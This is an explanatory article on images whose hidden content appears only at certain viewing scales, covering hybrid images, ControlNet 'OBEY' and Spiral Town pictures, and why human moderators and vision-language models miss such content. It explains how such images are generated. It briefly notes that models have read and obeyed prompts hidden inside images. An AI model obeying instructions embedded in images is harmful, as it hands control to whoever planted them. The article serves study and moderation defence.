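# Images whose content shows at one viewing scale and hides at another, and how reviewers miss it

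## How viewing distance and resolution decide what is seen

Some pictures contain content that is visible at one viewing size but not at another. A well-known example, made with an AI image generator, shows a crowd walking through a city street at night. From across a room, or on a screen zoomed far out, the arrangement of their clothing spells "OBEY". The street is the surface scene, meaning what the picture seems to show at first, and the word is the hidden content. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this picture in *Hate in Plain Sight* to introduce their study of AI-generated optical illusions.

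"OBEY" is harmless enough, but people have used the same trick to hide hate symbols and slogans in pleasant landscapes and spread them online. Reviewers can miss hidden content in AI-made images because they approve each image at one size, while the audience sees it at many. An editor who checks the picture at full width on a monitor sees only a street and misses the word that a reader sees in the thumbnail. Checking software also works at particular sizes, which may not match the reader's.

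### Coarse and fine content

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image. In a row of evenly spaced stripes, one dark stripe and one light stripe make a cycle. An image with a few wide cycles has a low spatial frequency, and one with many narrow cycles has a high spatial frequency. Photographs rarely contain neat stripes, but the Fourier transform, a standard mathematical technique, can rewrite any picture as a sum of striped patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. The low frequencies hold the broad shapes and the high frequencies hold the fine detail. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* (Tardif, Watson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a beach, where the boundary between sand and water is coarse information and the pole of a parasol several metres away is fine information.

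Researchers count cycles in two ways. Cycles per image is the count across the whole picture, so it is the same on a phone and on a billboard. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006) prefer this unit in *Hybrid images* because it does not depend on the file's pixel count. Cycles per degree is the count across one degree of the viewer's visual field, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, so it changes as the viewer moves closer or farther away.

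A low-pass filter blurs an image, keeping the broad shapes and removing the detail. A high-pass filter does the reverse, leaving something like a faint line drawing. Oliva and colleagues define a filter's cut-off as the frequency at which it lets through half the amplitude, so some content from beyond the cut-off always leaks through. This makes it hard to expose hidden content with a blur, because a weak blur leaves the surface scene dominant and a strong one erases the hidden content too. According to *Now You See the Hate* (2026), simple transforms can reveal a hidden message, but no single filter is best for every illusion.

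### The eye as a filter

Human vision itself filters images. To measure this filtering, researchers show people striped patterns and lower the contrast until the stripes are barely detectable. Sensitivity is one divided by that threshold contrast, so a person who needs 1% contrast has a sensitivity of 100. Plotted against spatial frequency, these values form the contrast sensitivity function, which *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes as the boundary between visible and invisible patterns.

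Sensitivity plotted against spatial frequency forms an upside-down U. Tardif and colleagues measured this curve in 96 young adults, who each judged in 336 trials whether faint stripes were horizontal or vertical, at seven frequencies from 0.5 to 30 cycles per degree. On average, the curve peaked at 3.62 cycles per degree. *Beauty and the beholder*, an article on visual preference, gives a similar population average of about 4, with individual peaks between 2 and 6, and describes sensitivity as falling sharply above the peak and more gently below it. Brady and Oliva (2012), in *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception*, give a much wider sensitive range of roughly 4 to 20 cycles per degree, although on the curve from Tardif and colleagues, sensitivity at 20 is only about an eighth of its peak.

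When a pattern is too fine for the eye to resolve, no amount of contrast makes it visible. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, mounted a display on rails and slid it towards and away from 18 observers to find the finest pattern each could make out. The average was 94 pixels per degree, well above the 60 that display makers have long assumed. One cycle needs at least two pixels, one dark and one light, so 94 pixels per degree equals 47 cycles per degree.

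Oliva and colleagues use cut-offs of 16 and 48 cycles per image in one of their examples. If a picture 20 cm wide has broad shapes at 16 cycles and detail at 48, it spans about 22.6 degrees when viewed from 50 cm. Dividing cycles by degrees gives 0.7 cycles per degree for the broad shapes and 2.1 for the detail. From 5 m, the picture spans about 2.3 degrees, and these frequencies rise to about 7 and 21. The formula that Tardif and colleagues fitted, using the average values for their adult participants, then gives a rough sensitivity for each case.

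| Viewing distance | Angle the picture spans | Broad shapes (16 cycles per image) | Detail (48 cycles per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 22.6° | 0.7 cycles per degree, sensitivity about 42 | 2.1 cycles per degree, sensitivity about 239 |
| 5 m | 2.3° | 7 cycles per degree, sensitivity about 215 | 21 cycles per degree, sensitivity about 31 |

Up close, the eye is nearly six times as sensitive to the detail as to the broad shapes, but from 5 m it is about seven times as sensitive to the broad shapes. Moving back makes everything in the picture appear smaller, which raises its spatial frequency at the eye and puts the detail in the range where sensitivity falls steeply.

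The detail fades first, but it may not disappear completely. At 5 m it is at 21 cycles per degree, well within the eye's limit of 47, so strong edges will still be visible. Even finer detail, at 120 cycles per image, would be at about 52 cycles per degree, too fine for the average observer to see. These sensitivities come from tests with faint stripes on a plain background, so they predict the order in which things fade fairly well, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person will read a particular word in a crowded scene.

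Brady and Oliva calculate that over ordinary viewing distances the eye behaves roughly as a low-pass filter, so an image's broad shapes are nearly always available to the viewer, even from close by, while the visibility of fine detail changes with distance. If the broad shapes of a street scene form a hidden word, a person at a monitor still receives the word, but the detail of the street masks it.

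What a viewer has just seen also affects which content they see. Brady and Oliva showed eight people faces with one expression in the coarse content and another in the fine. People walking towards the picture switched readings at about the distance predicted from judgements made standing still. When they walked backwards, they kept the fine reading for about 107 cm past the predicted distance. The lag was nearly the same when 18 other people watched the faces shrink on a screen. So an approver who opens an image at full size and slowly zooms out may well still see the street at a thumbnail size where someone new to the image would read the word.

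### Shrinking the file

Stepping back from an image has much the same effect as shrinking the file, and the figure from Ashraf and colleagues allows a rough conversion between the two. The average eye can resolve about 2,100 pixels across the width of a picture that spans 22.6 degrees. At 5 m, where the same picture spans 2.3 degrees, that falls to about 215, so a viewer there gets little more from the original than from a copy 215 pixels wide.

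Making such a copy is called downscaling. The copy has fewer brightness values, or samples, which limits the detail it can hold. Under the two-pixels-per-cycle rule, a copy 64 pixels wide can hold at most 32 cycles across. In the example above, it keeps the broad shapes at 16 cycles but cannot hold the detail at 48.

When software shrinks an image, its method determines what happens to detail too fine for the smaller copy. Well-designed software averages neighbouring pixels before sampling them, which acts as a low-pass filter and blends the detail into an even tone. Cruder software keeps single pixels and skips the rest. Suppose the original has alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, and the software keeps every second column. The copy is then solid black or solid white, depending on where the software started. With slightly different spacing, the copy shows broad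 bands that are not in the original. These false patterns, called aliasing, arise when software samples an image too sparsely for its detail. Aliasing also causes the shimmer on a presenter's striped shirt on television. Image-scaling attacks deliberately exploit it by altering a picture so that its downscaled copy shows something else.

### What reaches a machine reviewer

An AI system that checks images often receives a resized copy, because the online service may shrink a large file to fit its limits. The model's vision encoder then cuts the image into small square patches and converts them into visual tokens, strings of numbers that the rest of the model uses in place of the image. Vohra and Xu (2026) report in *Know When to Zoom* that each token covers 28 by 28 pixels in Anthropic's Claude models and 32 by 32 in the open model Qwen3.8.

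A patch of that size in a large copy of the "OBEY" picture might show a sleeve or part of a lapel, but no single patch contains a letter. The letters appear only in differences in brightness across many patches, so the encoder has to pick up those differences even though each patch also shows recognizable clothing. Training may add to the difficulty. Qu and colleagues examined CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Such text mostly describes whatever is most obvious in a picture, which they suggest teaches the encoder to follow the surface scene.

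*When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the patch features of an open model that fails to read text built into an image's coarse structure. The features carried strong evidence that text was present but only weak evidence of which characters it contained. Suppressing the fine detail improved the model's reading even when the number of visual tokens stayed the same. This suggests that fine detail interferes with the model's reading, much as it masks coarse content for people viewing an image up close, though the study could not rule out that having many tokens also hurts.

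In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) compared eight open vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, with the human contrast sensitivity curve. They showed each model patches of noise at controlled frequencies and contrasts and asked whether the image contained a pattern. Some models' curves resembled the human one in shape and some came closer in overall level, but none matched it in both. Sensitivity was mostly below the human level at low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, and some models exceeded that level at high frequencies. The answers also changed with the wording of the question, so the curves are less reliable than human ones, and all eight models were small by present standards.

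Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred images before passing them to image-recognition models and found that most of the models then made mistakes more like people's. One strong model rose from 0.28 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The blur that worked best was close to the filtering that human vision applies when a picture is shown for a fifth of a second, which is how long the human participants saw each one. Without the blur, the models seem to have relied on detail that people do not use at a glance.

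The evidence supports a mismatch between what machines and people see, but its size varies from model to model, and it is too simple to say that machines see detail and people see shapes. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites work showing that image classifiers often rely on texture more than overall shape. It also cites work arguing that the attention layers in transformer encoders, which combine information across patches, gradually reduce high-frequency detail as the layers go deeper.

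### Two directions of failure

Because of that mismatch, a review can fail in two opposite ways. In the first, people can see the content but the software misses it. Examples include the "OBEY" crowd and the images that Peng and colleagues took from a working moderation system, in which people read web addresses and slogans while models reported no text. Because the software passes these images, they reach the people they were meant for.

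A model can also detect image content that people miss. An adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to alter a model's output, can leave the picture looking untouched. Images can also carry hidden instructions. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) describes work by Pathade (2025) in which models read and carried out prompts embedded in images so that people would not detect them. These attacks target the model, and they get through when a person glances at the file and finds nothing wrong.

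Human review can therefore catch the first kind of failure if the reviewer looks at the right scale, but it offers little protection against the second kind.

### Who does the reviewing

Reviewers may be people, moderation classifiers or VLMs, and they differ in how freely they can change their view of an image. People can squint, step back or lean in whenever they suspect something, but their tools may limit them to one view. The annotators in the study by Qu and colleagues used labelling software that let the researchers control the image size, which helps consistency but would hinder a search for hidden words.

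A moderation classifier is software that labels an image safe or unsafe without being given a question. One of Microsoft's services, for instance, rates how likely each image is to contain hate, self-harm, sexual content or violence, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Because users can't instruct such a classifier to look for letters hidden in a crowd, they can change its result only by giving it a different version of the image.

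A VLM can take long instructions. The prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) contains a written policy that describes each type of forbidden content, with the community guidelines of the social network Bluesky as background. Adding a line about hidden messages may not be enough to reveal them. Qu and colleagues point out that an encoder such as CLIP produces a fixed set of numbers for a given image, whereas a person who is told there is a word in the crowd can look at the picture again in a different way.

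## Hybrid images: one picture that people read two ways

A hybrid image adds the broad shapes of one picture to the fine detail of another, so that the reading changes with distance. A familiar example comes from Aude Oliva's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). As Marcott explains on a page for MIT alumni, people see Albert Einstein up close and Marilyn Monroe from a few steps back. People can look at a picture again in a different way, but they rarely do unless something prompts them, and a well-made hybrid image contains nothing to prompt them.

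Oliva and the psychologist Philippe Schyns began making such pictures in the 1990s to study how people recognize scenes. Their work is useful evidence about human review because they knew which frequencies carried each picture and could ask people what they had seen. Later practical uses include on-screen text that only someone near the screen can read.

### How the two pictures combine

Oliva and colleagues give the construction in one line:

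H = I₁·G₁ + I₂·(1 − G₂)

I₁ is the picture seen from far away, I₂ is the picture seen up close, and H is the hybrid. G₁ and G₂ are both low-pass filters. Subtracting G₂ from 1 gives a high-pass filter, because the result blocks the low frequencies that G₂ passes.

The formula applies in the Fourier domain, which represents an image as a list of striped patterns and their strengths instead of as pixels. A filter assigns each spatial frequency a gain between 0 (remove the pattern) and 1 (keep it at full strength). Multiplying I₁ by G₁ leaves the wide stripes of the first picture almost untouched and weakens the narrow ones. Multiplying I₂ by 1 − G₂ does the opposite to the second picture. Adding the two results and converting back to pixels gives one ordinary still image.

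Each filter has its own cut-off, the frequency where its gain is one half. The filters are Gaussian, so the gain changes smoothly with frequency. The previous section's cut-offs of 16 and 48 cycles per image leave a gap between the two bands. At 24 cycles, inside that gap, the coarse picture has a gain of about 0.21 and the fine picture about 0.16, so neither contributes much. If both filters had their cut-off at 24, each picture would contribute at half strength there.

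A gap between the frequency ranges of the two pictures makes the switch from one to the other cleaner. As a viewer steps back, the frequencies the eye sees best correspond to fewer cycles per image. If both pictures are strong at the same frequencies, the viewer sees a mixture over a range of distances. Oliva and colleagues illustrate this with two hybrids of the same pair of faces, an angry man in the coarse content and a stern woman in the fine. The face looks ambiguous from close up when the filters overlap heavily, but when they overlap little, it looks like a woman from close up and a man from a few metres away. The researchers add that the gap matters most when the two pictures do not line up well.

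Even in a good hybrid, the frequency bands do not all switch at once. Oliva and colleagues split the better of the two face hybrids into narrow bands and displayed them separately. At reading distance, the coarser bands looked like the man and the finer ones like the woman. As a viewer steps back, the finer bands come to look like the man one by one, and the finest need the greatest distance. Enlarging the picture increases the distance at which it switches, so a reviewer at a big monitor may not get far enough away by leaning back in a chair.

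A simple filter can separate the two pictures in a hybrid because they occupy different frequency ranges, so blurring or shrinking the image may expose the coarse picture. Laying one transparent picture over another leaves both with the full range of frequencies, so people see the same mixture at every distance and no simple filter can separate them.

### Why people overlook the other picture

From far away, viewers lose the fine picture because their eyes cannot pick up enough of it. Up close, they see Einstein and miss Monroe, even though her broad shapes still reach the eye. Oliva and colleagues attribute this to how people group what they see.

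How well a hybrid image works depends heavily on how its two source images are aligned. One hybrid, made in three versions, combines a cheetah's face in the coarse content with a tiger's face in the fine content. In the first version the faces overlap without alignment, in the second the eyes coincide, and in the third the heads have the same pose and both the eyes and mouths coincide. Up close, the tiger in the third version masks the cheetah so well that viewers have trouble finding the cheetah. From a distance, the tiger's remaining edges blend into the cheetah's face.

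A line shared by both pictures can make the coarse one less noticeable up close. In another example, the coarse picture is an elephant whose back runs along the horizon of a landscape. The elephant stands out less to a close viewer, who can attribute its top edge to the sharp line of the horizon. Colour can have a similar effect. The paper pairs a bicycle in fine detail with a coarse motorcycle and colours only the bicycle, so people close to the picture take the motorcycle for shadows.

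Coarse content is made of soft blobs without exact outlines, so viewers have to group them to see a picture. People favour the simplest grouping, with few elements and preferably some symmetry, so Oliva and colleagues warn that a symmetrical or repetitive coarse picture tends to show through even at short range. They did not test emblems, but by the same reasoning a bold geometric emblem should be harder to hide from a close viewer than a face or a landscape.

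Some blobs in the coarse picture match nothing in the fine picture, and viewers tend to see these as noise. In the man-and-woman hybrid, a faint blotchiness remains visible up close. This is a weak clue for a reviewer, because bad lighting and heavy compression also make photographs blotchy.

According to Oliva and colleagues, once one reading of a successful hybrid dominates, viewers find it almost impossible to switch to the other deliberately until the viewing distance changes. Telling reviewers to watch for hidden pictures may therefore achieve little if they keep viewing the image at the same size.

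### What people report after a glance

*From Blobs to Boundary Edges* (Schyns and Oliva, 1994) reported the first experiments with hybrids, which tested whether people use coarse or fine content first. Participants saw a hybrid of two scenes, such as a city and a highway, for 30 or 150 milliseconds, then judged whether it matched an ordinary photograph. After 30 milliseconds they tended to match the hybrid by its coarse scene, and after 150 by its fine one.

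Participants could still see the detail at the shorter exposure, since they matched the fine content successfully when it was shown alone for 30 milliseconds. Schyns and Oliva concluded that people attend first to the coarse scale, which gives a quick, rough idea of the scene, and then use the detail to refine or reject that idea.

A later experiment found a different pattern. Brand and Johnson (2014), in *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures affects rapid scene categorization*, used the same four kinds of scene and exposures of 32 and 150 milliseconds. In a preliminary check, eight students could detect both scenes in a hybrid and were slightly better with the fine one. But when observers had to pick one category from a list, they chose the coarse scene more often at both exposures. The change from coarse to fine between 30 and 150 milliseconds may therefore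 depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

Expectation strongly affects which scene people name. Oliva and Schyns (1997), in *Coarse blobs or fine edges*, divided 24 people into two groups and first showed each person six pictures with a recognizable scene at one scale and meaningless structure at the other. The recognizable scene was always coarse for the first group and always fine for the second. The pictures then changed, without a break or announcement, to hybrids with a real scene at each scale. The first group named the coarse scene 73% of the time, and the second named the fine scene 72% of the time.

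Afterwards the experimenters showed each participant a hybrid, pointed out both scenes, and asked whether they had noticed any pictures like it. Of the 24 participants, 23 said they had seen only one scene at a time and were surprised to learn there had been two. Several remembered the pictures as noisy, as though seen through a dirty window.

How people read a hybrid image also depends on the question they are trying to answer. In the 1999 experiments that Oliva and colleagues summarize, participants saw hybrid faces for 50 milliseconds. They relied on the coarse face when asked about the emotion, but used the coarse and fine faces about equally often when asked whether the face was a man's or a woman's. Nobody reported two emotions or two genders in one picture. In *Perceptual Scale Information For Face Categorizations*, Schyns and Oliva combined a man's face and a woman's with different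 expressions, and likewise concluded that people perceived the same picture differently depending on the question.

People may register the second scene without being able to report it. In another of the 1997 experiments, 15 people named ordinary photographs, each shown after a 30-millisecond flash of a hybrid. They answered faster when the photograph matched either of the hybrid's scenes, by 25 milliseconds for the coarse scene and 47 milliseconds for the fine one.

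In a further experiment, Oliva and Schyns led 16 people to concentrate on coarse scenes. The researchers excluded the results of four who noticed that some pictures contained two scenes. The other 12 denied seeing any such pictures, but they named a coarse scene 29 milliseconds faster when the fine detail of the previous picture had shown the same kind of scene. A reviewer's sincere report of seeing only one scene is therefore weak evidence that the picture contains no other.

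Oliva and Schyns attribute the higher rate of noticing, four in 16 against one in 24, to the repetition of the pictures. If that is right, practice with known examples might help reviewers, but the numbers are too small to estimate how much.

### Moving closer and moving away

Reviewers can look at an image for longer than a fraction of a second and can change its size while they look. Brady and Oliva studied a similar situation, in which people walked backwards from a hybrid face, and found the lag described in the previous section.

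In the walking experiment, each of the 18 hybrid faces was 10.9 cm tall on the screen. Each combined a neutral expression at one scale with an angry, fearful, happy or surprised expression at the other, both from the same person. The two original faces appeared on either side for comparison.

In one set of trials, participants stood still at 12 distances from half a metre to 6 metres and said which original each hybrid resembled more. These answers gave the distance at which the two readings were equally likely. In the moving trials, the same people started at one end of the range, walked towards or away from the face, and stopped when it looked equally like both originals. The lag is the difference between the distance where they stopped and the distance predicted from the standing trials.

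In a second experiment, people did not walk but viewed faces that grew or shrank on a monitor one metre away. A third repeated the walking task with hybrids of places such as bedrooms and forests. For the monitor experiments, Brady and Oliva converted picture size into the equivalent walking distance.

| Pictures and method | People | Lag when approaching | Lag when moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
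| Faces, walking | 8 | 11 cm | 107 cm |
| Faces, changing size on a monitor | 18 | 12 cm | 109 cm |
| Faces on a monitor, comparison faces always large | 4 | 5 cm | 116 cm |
| Scenes, walking | 14 | 6 cm | 54 cm |

In the three main experiments, the lags were too small to distinguish from zero on approach but large when moving away. People walking backwards from a face did not call the two readings equal until they reached a distance at which they had chosen the fine face on only 23% of trials when standing still.

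Slow reactions cannot easily explain the difference between directions, because they would delay the answer in both. Brady and Oliva also considered whether the comparison faces were too small for people far from the screen to make out. They kept those faces large in a check with four more people, and the difference remained.

Their explanation is that holding on to the detailed reading is usually sensible. If an animal looks like a tiger from nearby and like a dog from farther away, it is probably still a tiger whose stripes the viewer can no longer see. But someone who walks towards an apparent dog and begins to see stripes has good reason to change their mind.

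The lag may be shorter for scenes because two different places fit together badly. Two expressions on one person's face overlap almost everywhere, but a bedroom and a forest do not, and this conflict may make people give up the first reading sooner. The difference in lag between faces and scenes narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, hidden content that closely fits its surface scene should also produce the longer lag.

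### From the laboratory to a review desk

All these experiments were laboratory tasks using pictures the researchers had made, and nobody was applying a content policy. Any advice for reviewers is therefore an inference from related evidence.

A reviewer who zooms out from full size presumably risks the same lag as the people who walked backwards. Starting with a thumbnail and enlarging it, or showing the thumbnail to a colleague who has not seen the large version, should avoid this.

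Closing the picture and reopening it small might also work. In the trials that served as the baseline without the lag, people stood still, the picture disappeared between judgements, and the distances came in random order. Brady and Oliva did not test such a break directly.

Unlike their participants, who had both possible answers in front of them, a reviewer does not know that a second answer exists. Brady and Oliva discuss a 1964 experiment in which Bruner and Potter showed people very blurred photographs that gradually came into focus. Starting with a heavy blur made the pictures harder to recognize later, apparently because people stuck with their first wrong guess. A thumbnail that is too small to read could mislead a reviewer in the same way, so starting small helps only if the reviewer then looks at several sizes.

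Most research on moderators has been about protecting them from distressing images. Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) cite an estimate that each moderator assesses about 700 to 2,000 difficult cases a day. Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that would leave 14 to 41 seconds per case. Even 14 seconds is more than 90 times the longer of the two exposures in the 1994 experiments, so the size at which moderators view a picture probably matters more than whether they see its coarse or fine content first.

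Some moderators already have a tool that could reveal the coarse picture in a hybrid image. Meta lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey to soften their effect, although Lewitzka and Takarangi note that access varies. Blurring weakens the fine picture and leaves the coarse one. But the tool is meant for images that look disturbing, so moderators would have little reason to blur a pleasant landscape.

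Reviewers may also dislike using blur. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tried grey and blurred images in a live review operation at Google. The grey images improved moderators' mood. Lewitzka and Takarangi report that the 37 moderators who worked with blurred images for two weeks felt less positive afterwards and found the blur frustrating. In Lewitzka and Takarangi's own simulation, 365 members of the public could choose the format of each image, and they chose blur only 14% of the time.

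Both studies measured how reviewers felt about disturbing images, but not whether blurring helped them find hidden ones. A direct test would mix hybrid images into a normal review queue and compare reviewers who see a thumbnail first with those who start at full size.

### A statistical trace

Software might be able to flag a hybrid without recognizing either picture. In an ordinary photograph, an edge that appears in one frequency band usually appears at the same place in the neighbouring bands. For example, the edge of a roof against the sky is a sharp change in brightness, which contributes to coarse, medium and fine frequencies.

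Oliva and colleagues examined this regularity with a Laplacian pyramid, a standard method of splitting an image into frequency bands. They used 12 bands from 8 to 128 cycles per image and calculated how strongly each correlated with the others. In a natural photograph, neighbouring bands correlated across the whole range. Two photographs laid transparently over each other gave the same pattern. When the researchers blurred a photograph and added random noise, the correlations disappeared in the bands that the noise dominated.

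In a hybrid with cut-offs at 16 and 48 cycles, the bands instead fell into two groups, one coarse and one fine. Bands correlated with others in their own group but little with those in the other group, because the two groups' edges came from different pictures.

Software that used this as a detection signal would not need a list of forbidden symbols or any idea of what the hidden picture showed. The boundary between the groups would also suggest how strongly to blur the image, which helps because no single filter suits every illusion.

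But Oliva and colleagues described the pattern as a difference between hybrids and natural images, and illustrated it with examples. They did not build a detector or measure how often one would be wrong. Ordinary images could well cause false alarms. A sharp caption over an out-of-focus background also has coarse and fine content with unrelated edges, and so does an animal photographed through wire mesh. Unrelated edges are therefore a better reason to send an image for a second look than to block it.

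The signal may also be weakest in the hybrids that deceive people best. Closely aligning the edges of the two pictures hides the coarse one and also raises the correlation between the two groups. The software would also have to examine the original file, because a resized copy too small to hold the fine picture contains only the coarse group. However, the hidden picture may be easy to see in such a copy.

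The test is less certain to work on the "OBEY" crowd and similar pictures. A generator draws people and clothing whose outlines and shading form the letters, rather than adding two separately filtered images. Many fine edges are therefore likely to fall where the coarse ones do, and the bands may not separate into two groups.

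## Image generators that hide a word or shape in a scene

The "OBEY" crowd picture comes from conditioned generation, in which a text prompt and a second input, such as a map of light and dark areas, together steer an image generator. Laptop Mag's *could these Stable Diffusion AI illusions manipulate your mind with hidden messages?* credits the picture to a user called 3deal, who made it with Stable Diffusion. People posted many such pictures in September 2023, after finding that software meant to decorate QR codes could also make them.

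### From QR codes to Spiral Town

On 6 June 2023, a Reddit user called nhciao posted a series of QR codes that looked like anime and Asian art. A QR code is a grid of dark and light squares that a phone converts into a web address or other text. It contains spare data for error correction, so a phone can still read a code that is dirty or damaged. This tolerance let nhciao turn the squares into pictures.

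Whether a phone could read the codes depended on its distance from them. Slashdot's *Redditor Creates Working Anime QR Codes Using Stable Diffusion* quotes a report from the technology site Ars Technica, which advised readers who had trouble to move the camera farther back. Several Slashdot readers also found that distance mattered, and one suggested that phones did better when they could not pick up the detail. Another reader got only two of eight codes to scan, so Creative Bloq's *These AI-generated QR code designs are pretty incredible* overstated how well they worked when it called them "fully functional". Fine detail interfered with the phone's reading of the coarse pattern, as it does for a person close to a hybrid image.

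A group called Monster Labs released a similar tool, QR Monster, as an add-on to Stable Diffusion. Hyperallergic's *Inside the Magical World of AI Prompters on Reddit* gives the example of a restaurant whose menu QR code is a picture of a pizza, with the pepperoni arranged to form the code. According to Creative Bloq, users discovered by accident that the tool could also hide other patterns and words.

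The picture that made this use famous appeared on Reddit on 10 September 2023, under the title "Spiral Town – different approach to qr monster". A user called Ugleh had given the generator a spiral instead of a QR code, and it drew a medieval town whose buildings and shadows followed the spiral. Know Your Meme's *Spiral Town / AI Spiral Art* records that a copy posted on X the next day got more than 67,000 likes in four days. Ugleh said the picture took about ten minutes. A second village, with a chequered pattern, followed three days later, and TechSpot's *Trippy AI-generated geometric villages attract plenty of praise* reports that one post of it reached almost 7 million views.

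Logos and words soon followed. On 16 September, an X user posted an anime scene containing the McDonald's logo as a warning about subliminal messages, and the "OBEY" crowd image was circulating by 19 September. The trend lasted into the winter. Snopes traced a set of images of spiral-shaped Iranian towns and landscapes to an Instagram account that posted them on 10 December. Other accounts copied them, sometimes without credit, and one copy received more than 110,000 likes, though many commenters recognized the images as AI-generated.

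### How ControlNet follows a shape

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. To train such a model, developers add random noise to existing pictures and have a neural network estimate what they added. Each noisy picture has the form

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the original picture, ε is the noise, and α_t sets the mixture of the two at step t. The picture is nearly clean when α_t is close to 1 and almost all noise when it is close to 0. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. It then repeatedly has the network estimate the noise, using the text prompt as a guide, and removes part of it until the picture is clean.

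A prompt says what should be in the picture but is a clumsy way to say where. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced ControlNet to give users control over layout. It freezes the original network, so that the numbers it learned in training (its weights) no longer change, and adds a trainable copy of part of it. The copy receives the layout map. For one block of the network, the combined output is

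y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

F is the block, x is its usual input, and c is the map converted into numbers. Θ stands for the frozen weights and Θ_c for the copy's trainable weights. Z₁ and Z₂ are connections whose weights all start at zero. At the first training step, both connections output zero, so the second term is zero and the block produces the same output as before. The copy's influence grows only as training proceeds. Random starting weights in the connections would have fed noise into a generator that already worked well.

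Zhang and colleagues found that the copy learns to follow its map abruptly. In one training run, the generator produced good pictures but did not follow the map until about step 6,133. The researchers also removed the text prompt from a random half of the training examples so that the copy had to learn to recognize what the map showed. When people ranked five methods of turning sketches into pictures, ControlNet ranked first for both quality and fidelity to the sketch.

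The maps in that paper include edges, human poses, depth and scribbles, but not QR codes. Other people trained the QR-code versions. For a QR code to scan, certain areas of the picture must be dark and others light, but it doesn't matter what those areas depict. A dark area can be a roof, a shadow or a coat. When Ugleh supplied a spiral, the map set the broad pattern of light and dark, and the prompt made the scene a medieval town.

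Apolinário Passos, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice's technology site Motherboard that the model blends in a pattern "while still making a coherent image at the same time" (Rose, 2023, *AI-generated ‘subliminal messages’ are going viral. Here’s what’s really going on*).

### Why the shape depends on scale

The hidden shape is usually much larger than the objects that form it, so it has a lower spatial frequency. Suppose a crowd scene hides a four-letter word that fills the width of the picture. Each letter is roughly a dark stroke, a light gap, another dark stroke and a light space, which makes two cycles, so the word has about eight cycles per image. The faces, lapels and shoes in the crowd have many times more.

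For a viewer 50 cm from a picture 20 cm wide, the word is at about 0.35 cycles per degree, where the eye is not very sensitive, and sharp, recognizable people appear on top of it. From 5 m, the word is at about 3.5 cycles per degree, almost exactly where the adults tested by Tardif and colleagues were most sensitive, and the detail of the clothing is hard to see. The word also remains when the picture is shrunk, because even a thumbnail 64 pixels wide can hold four times as many cycles as these letters need.

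The hidden word and the scene are separated less cleanly by spatial frequency than the two pictures in a hybrid image. The letters in a shape map have sharp edges, which contain both high and low frequencies, so some of the word's outline also appears in the fine detail. Someone looking at the image up close sees that outline as the edge of a sleeve or a wall.

### Two prompts in place of a shape map

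ControlNet needs a template image and a model trained to follow it. Researchers at the University of Michigan found ways to make images with two readings from text prompts alone, using generators not trained for the purpose. *Visual Anagrams* (Geng, Park and Owens, 2023) describes a method for making a picture that shows something different when someone turns it upside down, rotates it or rearranges its pieces. One prompt might describe the upright picture and another the inverted one.

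At each step, the software transforms the unfinished picture into each of the required views and has the network estimate the noise in each view under that view's prompt. It then turns the estimates back to the original orientation and averages them:

ε̃ = (1/N) · Σ vᵢ⁻¹( ε(vᵢ(x_t), yᵢ, t) )

N is the number of views, vᵢ is a transformation such as a flip, vᵢ⁻¹ reverses it, and yᵢ is the prompt for that view. Removing the averaged noise moves the picture a little towards every prompt at once. Geng and colleagues used this method to make pictures with up to four readings, including jigsaw puzzles with two solutions. Because the wrong subject sometimes showed through, they scored how well each view hid the other subjects as well as how well it matched its own prompt.

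Averaging works only if the transformed noise still looks like the noise used to train the network. Flipping a picture moves the pixels around without changing their values, so the noise keeps its statistics. The transformation must be orthogonal, which includes rotations, reflections and any other reordering of pixels. A blur is not orthogonal. Averaging four independent noise values, for example, halves their typical size, so the network would receive a picture with too little noise for that step. The method therefore cannot make a picture that changes with viewing distance.

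The same team solved this problem by leaving the unfinished picture alone and filtering the noise estimates instead. Geng, Park and Owens (2024), in *Factorized Diffusion*, start with any way of splitting an image into parts that add up to the whole. The network estimates the noise once for each prompt, and the software takes one part from each estimate:

ε̃ = Σ fᵢ(εᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the estimate made under prompt i, and fᵢ extracts the part of the image that this prompt should control. To make a hybrid image, the parts are the low and high frequencies:

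ε̃ = G(ε_far) + [ε_near − G(ε_near)]

G is a Gaussian blur, ε_far is the noise estimate for the picture seen from a distance, and ε_near is the noise estimate for the picture seen up close. This formula is the same as the one for hybrid images, except that it uses noise estimates instead of photographs and one filter instead of two.

The method works because each generation step is a weighted sum of the current picture and the noise estimate. Updating the picture's coarse and fine parts separately therefore gives the same result as updating the whole, so the coarse part can follow one prompt through every step while the fine part follows the other.

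This works better than generating two pictures separately and filtering them together, because the network makes both estimates from the same unfinished picture. When it estimates the noise for the close-up prompt, the coarse shapes of the other subject are already in its input, so it can produce details that fit them. Oliva and colleagues had to find two photographs that happened to align and then adjust them by hand. Factorized Diffusion also has a single cut-off, without the gap they recommended, so it depends on the two subjects being fitted to each other to keep the two readings apart.

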